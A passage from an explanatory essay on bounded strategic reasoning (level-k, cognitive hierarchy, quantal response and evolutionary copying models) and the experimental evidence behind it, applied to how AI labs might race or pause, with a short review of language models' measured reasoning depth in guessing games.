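Crawford, who had helped build that model, replied in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* (2018). He argued that even naive people can tell a game of matching from a game of hiding, so we have no reason to expect level 0 to be the same in both. People who want to match may also ask which choice would be best if both made it, which isn't level-k reasoning. He added that the model had described two other games well or fairly well, with level 0 set by the same principles and no extra free parameters.

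Crawford is right that his critics made a strong assumption, but if level 0 changes with the kind of game, as he replies, somebody has to work out how it changes before seeing the results. Crawford himself doubts that a general theory of what stands out to people is possible. He agrees that defining a model in advance is preferable, other things equal, but defends fitting one after seeing the results as a way to discover new facts.

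Some researchers have tried to fix the starting point, level 0, in advance. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), Wright and Leyton-Brown looked for general rules that derive level 0 from the payoffs of any game. *General Social Agents* (2025) used random choice as level 0 and an average depth of 1.5 to calculate predictions for 1,500 games without earlier human data. Models specified in advance can fail. *Going... going... wrong* (2021) tested the standard level-k predictions on auctions and found that bids strongly contradicted them. Switching to a cognitive hierarchy hardly reduced the errors.

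An AI race has no obvious starting point like the guess of 50 in the number-guessing game. A lab that ignored its rivals might keep last year's pace, go as fast as its computers allow, or follow its published safety policy. Anyone who explains a lab's behavior by its depth of reasoning should first choose one of these as the starting point.

### Other ways to depart from equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs but make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual version, the probability of choosing action *a*, with expected payoff *u*(*a*), is:

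*P*(*a*) = *e*^(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ *e*^(λ*u*(*b*))

The sum runs over all available actions *b*, and λ measures precision. In the two-lab stag hunt described earlier, pausing was worth 4*p* and racing 2 + *p*, where *p* was the chance that the rival would pause. With λ = 1, each lab pauses about 20% of the time. If each lab expects that rate from its rival, pausing is worth 0.8 and racing 2.2. The formula then gives odds of about four to one in favor of racing, so each lab does pause about as often as its rival expects.

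This model can also be too flexible. Crawford and colleagues report that it can fit any data set with one observation per player in each game if the researcher can choose any pattern of mistakes, although reasonable limits on the mistakes rule out some data sets.

Noise and shallow reasoning can also occur together. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) found evidence of both noisy choices and players who underestimate others in some experimental games. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), a model with only noisy level-1 players predicted first-time play well across 466 games.

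In cursed equilibrium, a model by the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin, players know how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on the others' private information. Suppose a firm is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner, who knows the value, and is worth 50% more to a buyer, who doesn't. If the buyer offers 60, the owner accepts only if the firm is worth less than that to the owner, so a firm sold at that price is worth on average 30 to its owner and 45 to the buyer. A buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals expects the firm to be worth 75, and so expects to gain 15 but loses 15 on average. Level-1 players make the same mistake if they think that others act at random.

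Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta treat depth of reasoning as a choice. In their model, a player takes another step only if the expected benefit is worth the effort. A player who understands four steps may act on only two if it thinks its opponent will take just one. Depth should rise with the stakes. Camerer and colleagues saw a hint of this in one guessing game, where raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person in each period roughly doubled the estimated average depth. Because the stakes in an AI race are so high, this model gives more reason to expect deep reasoning there than one with fixed levels does, though it still predicts shallow play by a lab that thinks its rivals are shallow.

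Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey extended the cognitive hierarchy to games played in stages, where players can learn about one another's depth of reasoning. Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, applied the extension to a puzzle in which each of two players sees the other's face but not their own, and both know that at least one face is dirty. A player who sees a clean face knows at once that their own is dirty. A player who sees a dirty face should wait a round, and if the other player hasn't spoken up by then, both faces must be dirty. A level-1 player misses this inference because it thinks the other acts at random and so learns nothing from the silence. Among players who work it out, deeper ones do so sooner. When Lin reanalyzed an earlier experiment, this model explained the results better than a cognitive hierarchy without learning.

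The level-k model is harder to extend, because a player who is certain of its rival's level cannot explain a move that a rival at that level would never make. In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023), the player then assumes that its rival reasons at the highest level below the player's own that fits the rival's moves so far. The paper suggests that this version may suit new or unique situations, while the cognitive hierarchy may suit situations where players have already learned how others tend to think. A race to build the first very powerful AI seems closer to a new or unique situation.

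### Players who copy what succeeds

Evolutionary models assume even less reasoning, since their players form no beliefs about rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 AI developers, each either SAFE or UNSAFE, who race in pairs. Developers earn a little in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. SAFE developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. UNSAFE developers skip them and move at a higher speed *s*, but risk a disaster, with probability *r*, that wipes out everything they have earned.

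A developer with average payoff *f*₁ copies the strategy of another with average payoff *f*₂ with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−β(*f*₂ − *f*₁))). This probability rises with the other developer's payoff, and β sets how strongly the difference in payoffs affects it. Occasionally, a developer tries the other strategy at random.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Suppose UNSAFE developers are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% risk of disaster. If a whole prize won at SAFE speed counts as 1, a developer's average payoffs per round are roughly:

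| | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **UNSAFE** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and because UNSAFE developers earn more against either kind of rival, others copy them.

More generally, developers do better if all of them are safe than if all are reckless when *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But copying favors SAFE only if SAFE earns more than recklessness against an even mix of safe and reckless rivals, which requires *r* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, copying leads developers to recklessness even though all of them would be better off safe, and Han and colleagues argue that regulation should require safety there. Above 0.78, safety spreads without regulation, while below 0.33 developers become reckless and are better off than if all were safe.

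Once the risk passes about 0.67, SAFE becomes the best reply to a SAFE rival, which makes the game a stag hunt. Fully strategic developers could then settle on both playing SAFE or both playing UNSAFE. Developers who copy successful strategies mostly end up UNSAFE if the risk is below 0.78 and SAFE if it is higher.

In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the distant prize, and safe developers usually prevail. When the risk is low, they can even be too careful, because developers would earn more on average by taking the risk.

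Threatening to retaliate doesn't help much in a short race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that adding developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move did not make the outcome safer, because an unsafe rival can win the prize before retaliation does it much harm. Who competes with whom matters more. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less unsafe behavior when a few developers had many connections and most had few. Giving every developer the same small number of connections made almost no difference.

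These results need care when applied to frontier AI. The finding that developers do better by being reckless when the risk is below 0.33 counts only their own payoffs and leaves out harm to everyone else. Developers in the model also compare average payoffs that already include the losses from disasters. Real labs would see only a handful of rivals, so a lab that had cut corners and been lucky would look worth copying. If the first disaster were too severe to recover from, nobody would get the chance to learn from it.

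## When limited reasoning speeds up a race and when it slows it

Labs that think only a step or two ahead may race faster or slower than fully strategic labs would. A made-up example with two labs shows what determines which happens.

### Two labs choosing a speed

Each lab picks a speed *r*, and its payoff is:

(*a* + *m* × rival's speed) × *r* − *r*²/2

Here *a* is the lab's own reason to hurry, and *m* is how much the rival's speed adds to that reason or takes away from it. The last term is the cost of speed. One more unit of speed gains the lab *a* + *m* × rival's speed and costs it *r*, so its best reply is the speed at which the two are equal:

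*r* = *a* + *m* × rival's speed

Speeds are complements if *m* is positive and substitutes if it is negative. A rival's speed could also harm the lab directly, for example by making a disaster more likely, but this would change the lab's best reply only if the harm depended on the lab's own speed.

With *a* = 20 and *m* = 0.6, both labs choose 50 in equilibrium. They also choose 50 with *a* = 80 and *m* = −0.6, so a forecaster who assumes fully strategic labs would predict the same race in both cases. Level-k labs would do something else, depending on how fast they think a level-0 rival goes:

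| Level | Complements, level 0 at 0 | Complements, level 0 at 100 | Substitutes, level 0 at 0 | Substitutes, level 0 at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 32 | 68 | 32 | 68 |
| 3 | 39.2 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 39.2 |
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When speeds are complements, labs that picture an unthinking rival as idle go slower than the forecast at every level of reasoning, and labs that picture it going flat out go faster. When speeds are substitutes, these effects are reversed at odd levels and the same at even levels.

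The error shrinks by 40% with each step, so labs that reasoned far enough would end up at 50. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) describes similar convergence in a market with two competitors. Labs converge here because *m* lies between −1 and 1. If they reacted more strongly, each extra step would take them further from the equilibrium.

The forecast can also be right by accident. If level-0 labs choose speeds from 0 to 100 at random, their average is 50, and labs at every higher level choose 50.

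Reasoning further about rivals doesn't always make a race safer. Suppose speeds are complements. If labs assume their rivals will run as fast as their computers allow, shallow reasoning speeds up the race, and another step of reasoning would slow it down. But if they assume their rivals will stick to cautious published policies, shallow reasoning keeps the race slow, and a lab that reasons further will go faster.

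### Pausing or racing

Depth of reasoning makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the dominant strategy, so every lab above level 0 races, as do fully strategic labs. An observer therefore can't tell how far ahead a racing lab thinks, and teaching the lab to think further would not change its choice.

In the stag hunt, pausing is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. A level-1 lab races because it expects its rival to pause or race with equal probability. A level-2 lab expects a level-1 rival to race, so it races too, as does every higher level. The cognitive hierarchy model gives the same result. These labs get 2 each, although mutual pausing is also an equilibrium and would give them 4 each.

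Unlike when labs choose a speed, further steps of reasoning don't correct the starting belief here. If level-0 labs paused 70% of the time instead of 50%, a level-1 lab would expect a payoff of 2.8 from pausing and 2.7 from racing, so it would pause, as would every lab at a higher level. A modest change in what labs assume about a level-0 rival can therefore switch the outcome from a race to a pause, but extra reasoning doesn't change it.

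Changing the payoffs can also lead labs to pause. If a mutual pause were worth 6 instead of 4, pausing would be better whenever the rival paused more than 40% of the time, so a level-1 lab, which expects its rival to flip a coin, would pause. With four coin-flipping rivals, any one of which could prevent a mutual pause by racing, the mutual pause would have to be worth more than 33 for a level-1 lab to try it.

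In Chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both labs. It is a game of substitutes, so successive levels alternate between racing and pausing. If level 0 races, level 1 pauses to avoid the disaster, level 2 races because it expects its rival to pause, and level 3 pauses again. Two level-1 labs both pause and get 3 each. With one more step of reasoning, two level-2 labs are each sure that the other will pause, so both race and get −1 each.

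### Why a few unthinking players can matter so much

So far the labs have all reasoned to the same depth. Now suppose that one of five labs runs at 100 whatever happens, and that the other four know this and are fully strategic. Each of the four responds to the average speed of the other labs, with the same two best-reply formulas as before. If the four ignored the fast lab and stayed at 50, the average speed of all five would be 60. When speeds are complements, the four labs speed up to about 64, which raises the average to 71. They slow to about 45 when speeds are substitutes, and the average falls to 56.

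A lab that stays slow whatever the others do has just as much influence. If the fifth lab stayed at 0, the average would fall to 29 with complements but only to 44 with substitutes.

The economists Camerer and Fehr argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that incentives determine which kind of player shapes the outcome. A selfish minority can make a whole group uncooperative if its behavior gives the public-spirited majority a reason to copy it, and a public-spirited minority can sometimes have the opposite effect. By this argument, predicting a race requires knowing both how many labs are careless and whether the careful ones gain by following them.

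The cognitive hierarchy model shows the same contrast. With an average depth of 1.5 and level-0 labs choosing a speed of 0, the two-lab formulas give an average speed of 19 with complements and 49 with substitutes, compared with an equilibrium speed of 50. With substitutes, level-1 labs overshoot to 80, and level-2 labs, who expect a mixture of 0 and 80, choose 51. The average of 49 is so close to equilibrium partly by luck. An average depth of 1 would give 14 with complements and 44 with substitutes, which is still a large gap.

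*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2007) tested the idea in an experiment with 76 students in Zurich. Groups of four set prices for 30 rounds. In one version, a student's best price rose with the average price set by the rest of the group, and in the second it fell equally steeply. The incentives were otherwise the same, including the cost of a given mistake. After 15 rounds, Fehr and Tyran halved the money supply, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. They announced the change and handed out new payoff tables before anyone chose again, so fully strategic students would have moved to the new prices at once.

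With substitutes, prices moved almost immediately to the new equilibrium. The average price was 1.2 below equilibrium in the first round after the change, and the difference was never statistically significant. With complements, the average started 6.6 above equilibrium and stayed significantly above it for eight rounds. Over the first two rounds, 67% of students chose exactly the equilibrium price with substitutes, compared with only 23% with complements.

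The students also wrote down the average price they expected from the others. In both versions, their own prices were close to best replies to those expectations. With complements, however, many students wrongly expected the others to stay near the old price.

Fehr and Tyran used simulations to see how much a few rational players would speed up convergence. When all four players expected the previous round's prices to continue, prices took until the 12th round to reach equilibrium, both with substitutes and with complements. Replacing one of the four with a player who predicted the others correctly cut this to the third round with substitutes, but only to the 11th with complements, because the rational player's best price is then close to the others' prices even when those are away from equilibrium.

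That can't be the whole explanation, because no single mixture of rational and backward-looking players fitted both versions. Students also formed better beliefs with substitutes, where 49% had rational expectations after the change, compared with 26% with complements. Fehr and Tyran suggest that people notice an error sooner when it is large and costly. In one of their calculations, a player who expects the old price to continue misjudges the actual average by 17 with substitutes but by only 2 with complements, so players who share that mistake have little reason to notice it.

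Part of the contrast may come from the design of the experiment. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that different entries stood out in the two versions' payoff tables. Changing these entries reduced the gap in initial price adjustment by 59%, so the gap is probably smaller than the original experiment suggested. The rest of the gap seemed to arise because participants saw fewer strategies as viable with substitutes. Practice doesn't quickly remove the problem, since groups with complements still did not adjust immediately when Cooper, Schneider and Waldman (2021) repeated the same change several times in *Limited rationality and the strategic environment*.

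Labs have a harder task than these students, who could look up every payoff and saw the average price after each round. If labs' speeds are complements, new evidence of danger might slow the race only gradually, even if it convinced every lab that slowing down would be best for all. Each lab would expect the others to stay close to the old pace, and would be partly right because they would expect the same of it.

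### Which case the AI race resembles

*Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) lists price competition between firms that sell different products as a game of complements, and competition over how much to produce as a game of substitutes. The AI race has some features of both.

Shared danger is the main argument for treating labs' decisions to hold back as strategic complements. A lab's restraint adds little safety if a rival is about to cause the disaster anyway, but it may add a lot if the rival is holding back too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that once the risk is high enough relative to the profit from going further, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. People may also react this way without calculating. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) find that opponents' behavior and the fear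 of falling behind both contributed to unsafe choices.

The argument that efforts are substitutes treats the race as a standard contest for a prize, in which each player's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) notes that with at least three players, efforts are substitutes near the equilibrium. For a prize worth 100, a lab's best effort is about 22 if its rivals' efforts add up to 10, and 25 if they add up to 25. But if they add up to 60, its best effort falls to about 17, because winning would take too much effort. The same lab can thus treat efforts as complements when its rivals make little effort and as substitutes when they make a lot.

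Whether a lab should hold back or match a rival's speed can also depend on whether it is ahead or level. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe a strategy in which the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety research, while the follower races to catch up. The follower's racing adds no risk as long as it stays behind. When the two firms are level and close to the safety threshold, both pace themselves.

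Gan models a race between *N* identical labs in which one slows down slightly. The others slow down too only if the prize for commercial leadership is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps whoever wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The multiplier is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 15 for five. The size of the prize matters because a rival's slowdown improves the other labs' odds of winning. If the prize is nearly all a lab could end up with, better odds leave it less to gain from hurrying and more to lose in a catastrophe.

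Closely matched labs that fear a common disaster therefore have the strongest reasons to treat speeds as complements, especially if there are only two or three labs. The case is weaker for a field of five, or for a laggard with little chance of winning. Nobody has measured the prize well enough to say which side of Gan's threshold real labs fall on.

The strength of the reaction matters as much as its direction. Gan's three-lab example is exactly at the threshold, so the others don't respond at all to a slight slowdown. When one lab cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 10%, the other two go only from 50% to 46%. This 4-point response to a 40-point cut is roughly equivalent to setting *m* to 0.1 in the two-lab example. With *a* = 45, the equilibrium would still be 50, and a level-1 lab that expected its rival to race at the maximum of 100 would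 choose 55. If real labs react to each other this weakly, it matters little how many steps ahead they think, and a forecast that treats them as fully strategic will be wrong mainly when it misjudges what they want.

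## Experiments that measure how many steps people reason

A student who guesses 33 in the guessing game may have reasoned one step from 50, or may just like 33. Experimenters try to tell the two apart by changing the rules, giving the same person many games, recording what people look up before they choose, or asking them to explain their choices. Most students whose reasoning can be classified this way take one to three steps when a game is new to them.

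### Reading a level from a choice

Nagel ran ten sessions of the guessing game with 166 people, 15 to 18 at a time. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round received 20 German marks, then about $13. The multiplier was 1/2 in three sessions, 2/3 in four and 4/3 in three.

With a multiplier of two thirds, the average guess in the first round was 37, and nobody guessed 0. Nagel counted steps by setting an interval around the guess that each number of steps predicts, such as 30 to 37 for one step and 20 to 25 for two. Almost half of the guesses fell in these two intervals, and at most a tenth showed three or more steps. The best guess was about 25, so people who took two steps did well, while anyone who took five would have lost.

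A single guess can't show how a player arrived at it. Someone who guesses 22 may expect the others to guess 33 and take two thirds of that. But the same player could also reach 22 by assuming that nobody will guess above 67 and that the others will spread their guesses evenly below that, then taking two thirds of their average.

*Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) used games designed to separate such explanations. At the University of California, San Diego, 88 people, mostly students, each played 16 games, with a new partner each time, and learned the results only at the end. Players earned more the closer their guess was to their partner's guess multiplied by a personal target. The targets and the permitted ranges of guesses changed from game to game.

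Suppose Ann must guess between 100 and 900 and has a target of 1.5, while Ben must guess between 300 and 500 and has a target of 0.7. Ann's guess depends on her level:

- **Level 1:** She expects Ben to guess 400, the middle of his range, so she guesses 600.
- **Level 2:** She expects Ben to guess 0.7 times the middle of her own range, or 350, so she guesses 525.
- **Level 3:** She expects Ben to guess 0.7 times 600, or 420, so she guesses 630.
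- **Equilibrium:** Ben guesses 500 and Ann guesses 750.

If Ann's target drops from 1.5 to 1.3, her level-1 guess falls only to 520, but her equilibrium guess falls to 390. The product of the two targets is now less than 1, so a long chain of best replies pushes both guesses down instead of up. A player who barely reacts to such a change is probably not working out the equilibrium.

Of the 88 players, 43 matched one type exactly in at least seven games. Twenty of them were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, and 8 played the equilibrium. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 whole-number guesses, so luck can't explain these matches. The other 45 players were harder to classify.

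For most players, the ranges and targets were hidden in boxes on a screen, and the computer recorded which boxes they opened. Costa-Gomes and Crawford worked out which boxes each type of player needs to open. A level-1 player needs only the partner's range and their own target. A level-2 player also needs their own range and the partner's target, because a level-1 partner would use those. An equilibrium player starts by comparing the two targets. Someone who makes level-2 guesses without looking at the partner's target must have reached them some other way than by level-2 reasoning.

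Using both guesses and look-ups, the researchers could reliably classify 55 players: 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2, 1 at level 3, 10 who played the equilibrium and 1 who predicted the others correctly. They also trained other participants to find the equilibrium and had them play against a computer that always chose it. A large majority could find it, so lack of ability is not the main reason that untrained players missed it, although about a fifth of the recruits for the training sessions failed a test or withdrew.

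In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) used a game that leaves less room for other explanations of players' choices. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, so asking for 19 takes one step of reasoning, 18 takes two and 17 takes three.

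The players were 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. In equilibrium, players would ask for 17, 18 or 19 only 45% of the time, but 74% of the students did. Most of the students who asked for these amounts explained afterward that they had reasoned step by step. Those who asked for smaller amounts often said they had guessed, and only one described a fourth step.

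Stopping at three steps, which meant asking for 17 shekels, paid well. Since 30% of the students asked for 18, asking for 17 earned 17 + 0.3 × 20 = 23 shekels on average, compared with 22.4 for asking for 16 and 16.2 for asking for 15.

Arad and Rubinstein infer that people stop there because they don't believe others will take more than two steps. They add that most people can't follow a sentence with four layers of one person thinking about what another thinks. But a player doesn't need to hold all the layers in mind at once, and can work out one step, write down the answer and use it for the next. A lab could continue this way for as many steps as it liked, but it would still have to estimate how many steps its rivals will take.

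### Expertise

Lab leaders and heads of government have more experience than undergraduates, far more at stake, staff to consult, and years in which to learn about their rivals. Any of these might make them reason more steps ahead.

Camerer and colleagues fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to 24 sets of guessing-game data and found a mean depth of 1.6 steps and a median of 1.3. The groups differed widely:

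| Group | People | Average guess | Average depth in the cognitive hierarchy | Level-k equivalent of the average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| German students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| American high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
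| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The last column uses the formula 50 × (2/3)^*k* to convert each group's average guess into a number of steps, *k*. It shows that the same behavior can count as two steps in one model and three in another, so step counts from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same model.

Chief executives are level with students in both columns. There were only 20 of them, and the 90% confidence interval for their average depth runs from 0.3 to 1.8, but the whole interval is well below the estimate for portfolio managers. Running a company doesn't seem to teach people to play this game, whereas mathematical training or work in financial markets might. The newspaper readers are a less useful comparison because they chose to enter a contest, which probably appealed more to people who enjoy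 puzzles.

Game theorists may also have guessed low, with good reason, because they expected to face other game theorists. But their most common guess, 0, was too low, since the winning number would have been about 13. Many experts who knew the equilibrium thus overestimated how many others would play it. A lab that hires game theorists could make the same mistake about its rivals.

### Stakes

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) presents a model in which people think further when it is worth the effort. Alaoui and Penta tested it on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona, who played a version of the 11–20 game. The bonus for asking for exactly one token less than the opponent was 20 tokens (€1) in some rounds and 80 tokens (€4) in others. With the larger bonus, students chose numbers that correspond to more steps of reasoning.

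But the larger bonus also makes a low request a better gamble. Asking for one token less gives up that token for certain. With a bonus of 20, the student must raise the chance of winning the bonus by at least 5 percentage points to break even, but with a bonus of 80, just over 1 point is enough. A student who is unsure what the opponent will do might therefore ask for less without reasoning through more steps.

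One of Arad and Rubinstein's variants is evidence against this explanation. Choosing any number below 20 cost the same three shekels, so taking more steps cost nothing extra, yet students still rarely went beyond three. On balance, higher stakes probably do make people think further, but a rise from €1 to €4 is weak evidence about decisions worth billions.

Alaoui and Penta also varied the opponent. In some sessions, mathematics and science students played both each other and humanities students. In others, a test divided the students into high and low scorers. Students took fewer steps against opponents they thought less sophisticated. They also took account of what the opponent expected. The experiment tested this by, for example, having a science student play against a number that a humanities student had chosen for a game with another humanities student.

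The stakes also matter. According to *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, the value of another step of reasoning in Alaoui and Penta's model is essentially the most it could raise a player's payoff. That value is zero in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, even if humanity's survival depends on the outcome, but it could be large in a stag hunt. High stakes should therefore lead a lab to reason further only when a better prediction could change its choice.

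### Groups and practice

Labs and governments usually decide in groups. Kocher and Sutter (2005), in *The Decision Maker Matters*, had individuals and small groups play the guessing game. Groups started out no smarter than individuals, but they learned faster and did significantly better when the two competed.

This gives some reason to expect a lab's leadership team to reason more steps ahead than its chief executive would alone, at least after a few rounds, but less reason to expect this advantage in the lab's first decision about whether to pause. The advantage may also shrink when members of a group want different things, as Meta's chief scientist and chief executive seemed to in July.

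Practice changes people's guesses more clearly than it changes how many steps they reason. In Nagel's four sessions with a multiplier of two thirds, the median guess was between 28 and 35 in the first round and between 3 and 10 by the fourth. Guesses could fall this far without much deeper reasoning because players saw the average after each round and could start from it instead of from 50. Measured from that average, two steps remained the most common choice in every later round. Its share rose from 31% in the second round to 48% in the fourth, while choices beyond three steps never made up more than 8%.

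Nagel thought that most players followed a simpler rule. Those who had guessed too high in the last round cut their guesses more sharply in the next, and those who had guessed too low cut them less. About 73% of the adjustments fitted this rule. Players can therefore approach an equilibrium without working it out.

In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter found that people learned little, if anything, from playing the game repeatedly. This may be because the best replies form a cycle. The best reply to 19 is 18, the best reply to 18 is 17, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20. Time pressure brought choices closer to the equilibrium, perhaps by coincidence, so play that looks more strategic can come from less thought. Lindner and Sutter argue that players in a hurry rely on intuition and feel less drawn to the high numbers.

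Labs get plenty of practice in some parts of the race. They see one another's model releases and can adjust their own schedules, much as Nagel's players adjusted their guesses. They would have much less experience with an agreement to stop training, and a lab that misjudged its rivals might not get a chance to correct its mistake.

### Whether a level carries over between games

If a person's level were a stable trait, an analyst could measure it in one setting and use it to predict behavior in another. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's results offer some support for stability, since almost half of their players matched the same type in at least seven of 16 games, but those games were very similar.

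Even a small change to the rules can shift the measured level. Arad and Rubinstein gave out three versions of their game at random in the same classes, later adding one more class to the third. In one variant, a player who asked for 20 also won the bonus if the other asked for 11. In the other, every number below 20 cost the same. The table shows what share of students made each choice:

| Choice | Steps | Basic game | Bonus possible at 20 | Equal cost below 20 |
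|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 16 or lower | 4 or more | 20% | 7% | 16% |

Both variants drew attention to 20. Arad and Rubinstein think this led more students to expect others to choose 20, and to stop reasoning after one step. Similar students played all three versions, so their abilities can't explain the difference.

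Kader and Lee report that Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, also found that people's strategic reasoning can differ from one game to another. An analyst who has watched a lab price its products or bid for chips, or a government negotiate over trade, therefore can't assume that it will reason to the same depth about a pause. That depth depends partly on the game and partly on who the rivals are, so it is misleading to call a lab or government "a level-2 player" as if this were a fixed trait.

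Group averages seem to carry over from one game to another better than individual levels do. Across 60 estimates from other games, Camerer and colleagues found a median depth of 1.55 steps, with half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. They also predicted choices in each of five sets of games using the depth estimated from the other four. These predictions were closer to the actual choices than equilibrium predictions in all five sets, though only barely in the market-entry games.

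The average number of steps still varies with the kind of game. The best single estimate was 1.7 for one set of games and 0.7 for market entry. In unpublished data on signaling games, where players must infer what others know from their actions, Camerer and colleagues estimated a depth below 1. They suggest that such inferences take up more working memory. If so, labs and governments may interpret each other's warnings less carefully than they predict each other's speed.

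Forecasting the AI race with several depths of reasoning is safer than picking one, because the experiments don't measure depth precisely enough to tell level 1 from level 2. This matters most if labs' speeds are strategic substitutes, since forecasts based on those two levels can then err in opposite directions.

### AI models as advisers

A lab or government could ask an AI model to do the reasoning. Kader and Lee (October 2025) tested six models on the guessing game, Costa-Gomes and Crawford's game and the 11–20 game. Three were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering: OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The others were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They collected 100 separate answers from each model in the standard guessing game.

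The reasoning models averaged at least one to two levels above the others in that game, and o1-preview and Claude 4 Sonnet were well above the human participants in earlier experiments. Across all three games, the reasoning models often did better than people, while the other models generally did worse. All the models improved when they played repeatedly and saw the results, and the reasoning models improved faster.

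Language models may do well in famous games because their training data contain the answers. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) checked this in *LLMs as Strategic Agents* by adding a new game, a six-by-six table of payoffs with no story. They told each model how deeply its opponent reasoned and asked for the best reply. Most models could answer correctly even when the opponent reasoned fairly deeply. In the guessing game, many errors were in arithmetic.

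Without instructions on how deep to reason, OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode and DeepSeek's R1 most often stopped at level 3 in the guessing game. Their average depths in the cognitive hierarchy were between 3.3 and 3.7, close to the average for game theorists. The smaller o3-mini most often went to level 9, which isn't necessarily better. With a multiplier of two thirds, a level 9 guess is 1.3, which would be far from the winning number in every human group in the table above.

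In more complicated games, the AI models sometimes used rules of thumb instead of step-by-step reasoning. These rules differed between models and did not match known human biases. An analyst therefore can't assume that a lab following an AI model's advice would misjudge its rivals in the same ways people do.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Reasoning*, had GPT-4 predict what less sophisticated rivals would do before choosing its own move. This raised its average reasoning depth in the guessing game from 0.25 to 1.89, about the same as the 1.91 they give for readers of financial newspapers.

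All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones can probably follow longer chains of reasoning. That would help a lab that can't work out its best reply, but not one that misjudges its rivals. For example, two labs might each ask an AI model for the best move against a typical human executive, when both executives are following a model's advice.

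## Race experiments with people and with AI models

Guessing games and the 11–20 game show how people predict one another, but players don't have to choose between safety and speed. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an online experiment that included that choice. They paired players at random, and each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy".

### A race with private risk

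In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company one step forward, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Unsafe also earns a player more tokens in that round, whatever the rival does:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. Whoever has gone further wins 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

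Choosing Unsafe can hurt players only at the end of the race, when those who win or tie may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in it. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 90% cap, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 30% chance of a setback. The loser faces no such risk and keeps the tokens earned during the race.

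One player's accident therefore never harms the other. The experiment can't show how people race when a catastrophe would hit everyone, which is the main danger in most models of the AI race.

Suppose each player had to choose the same action throughout. The formulas in the paper then give these average payoffs:

| Cap | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
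| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
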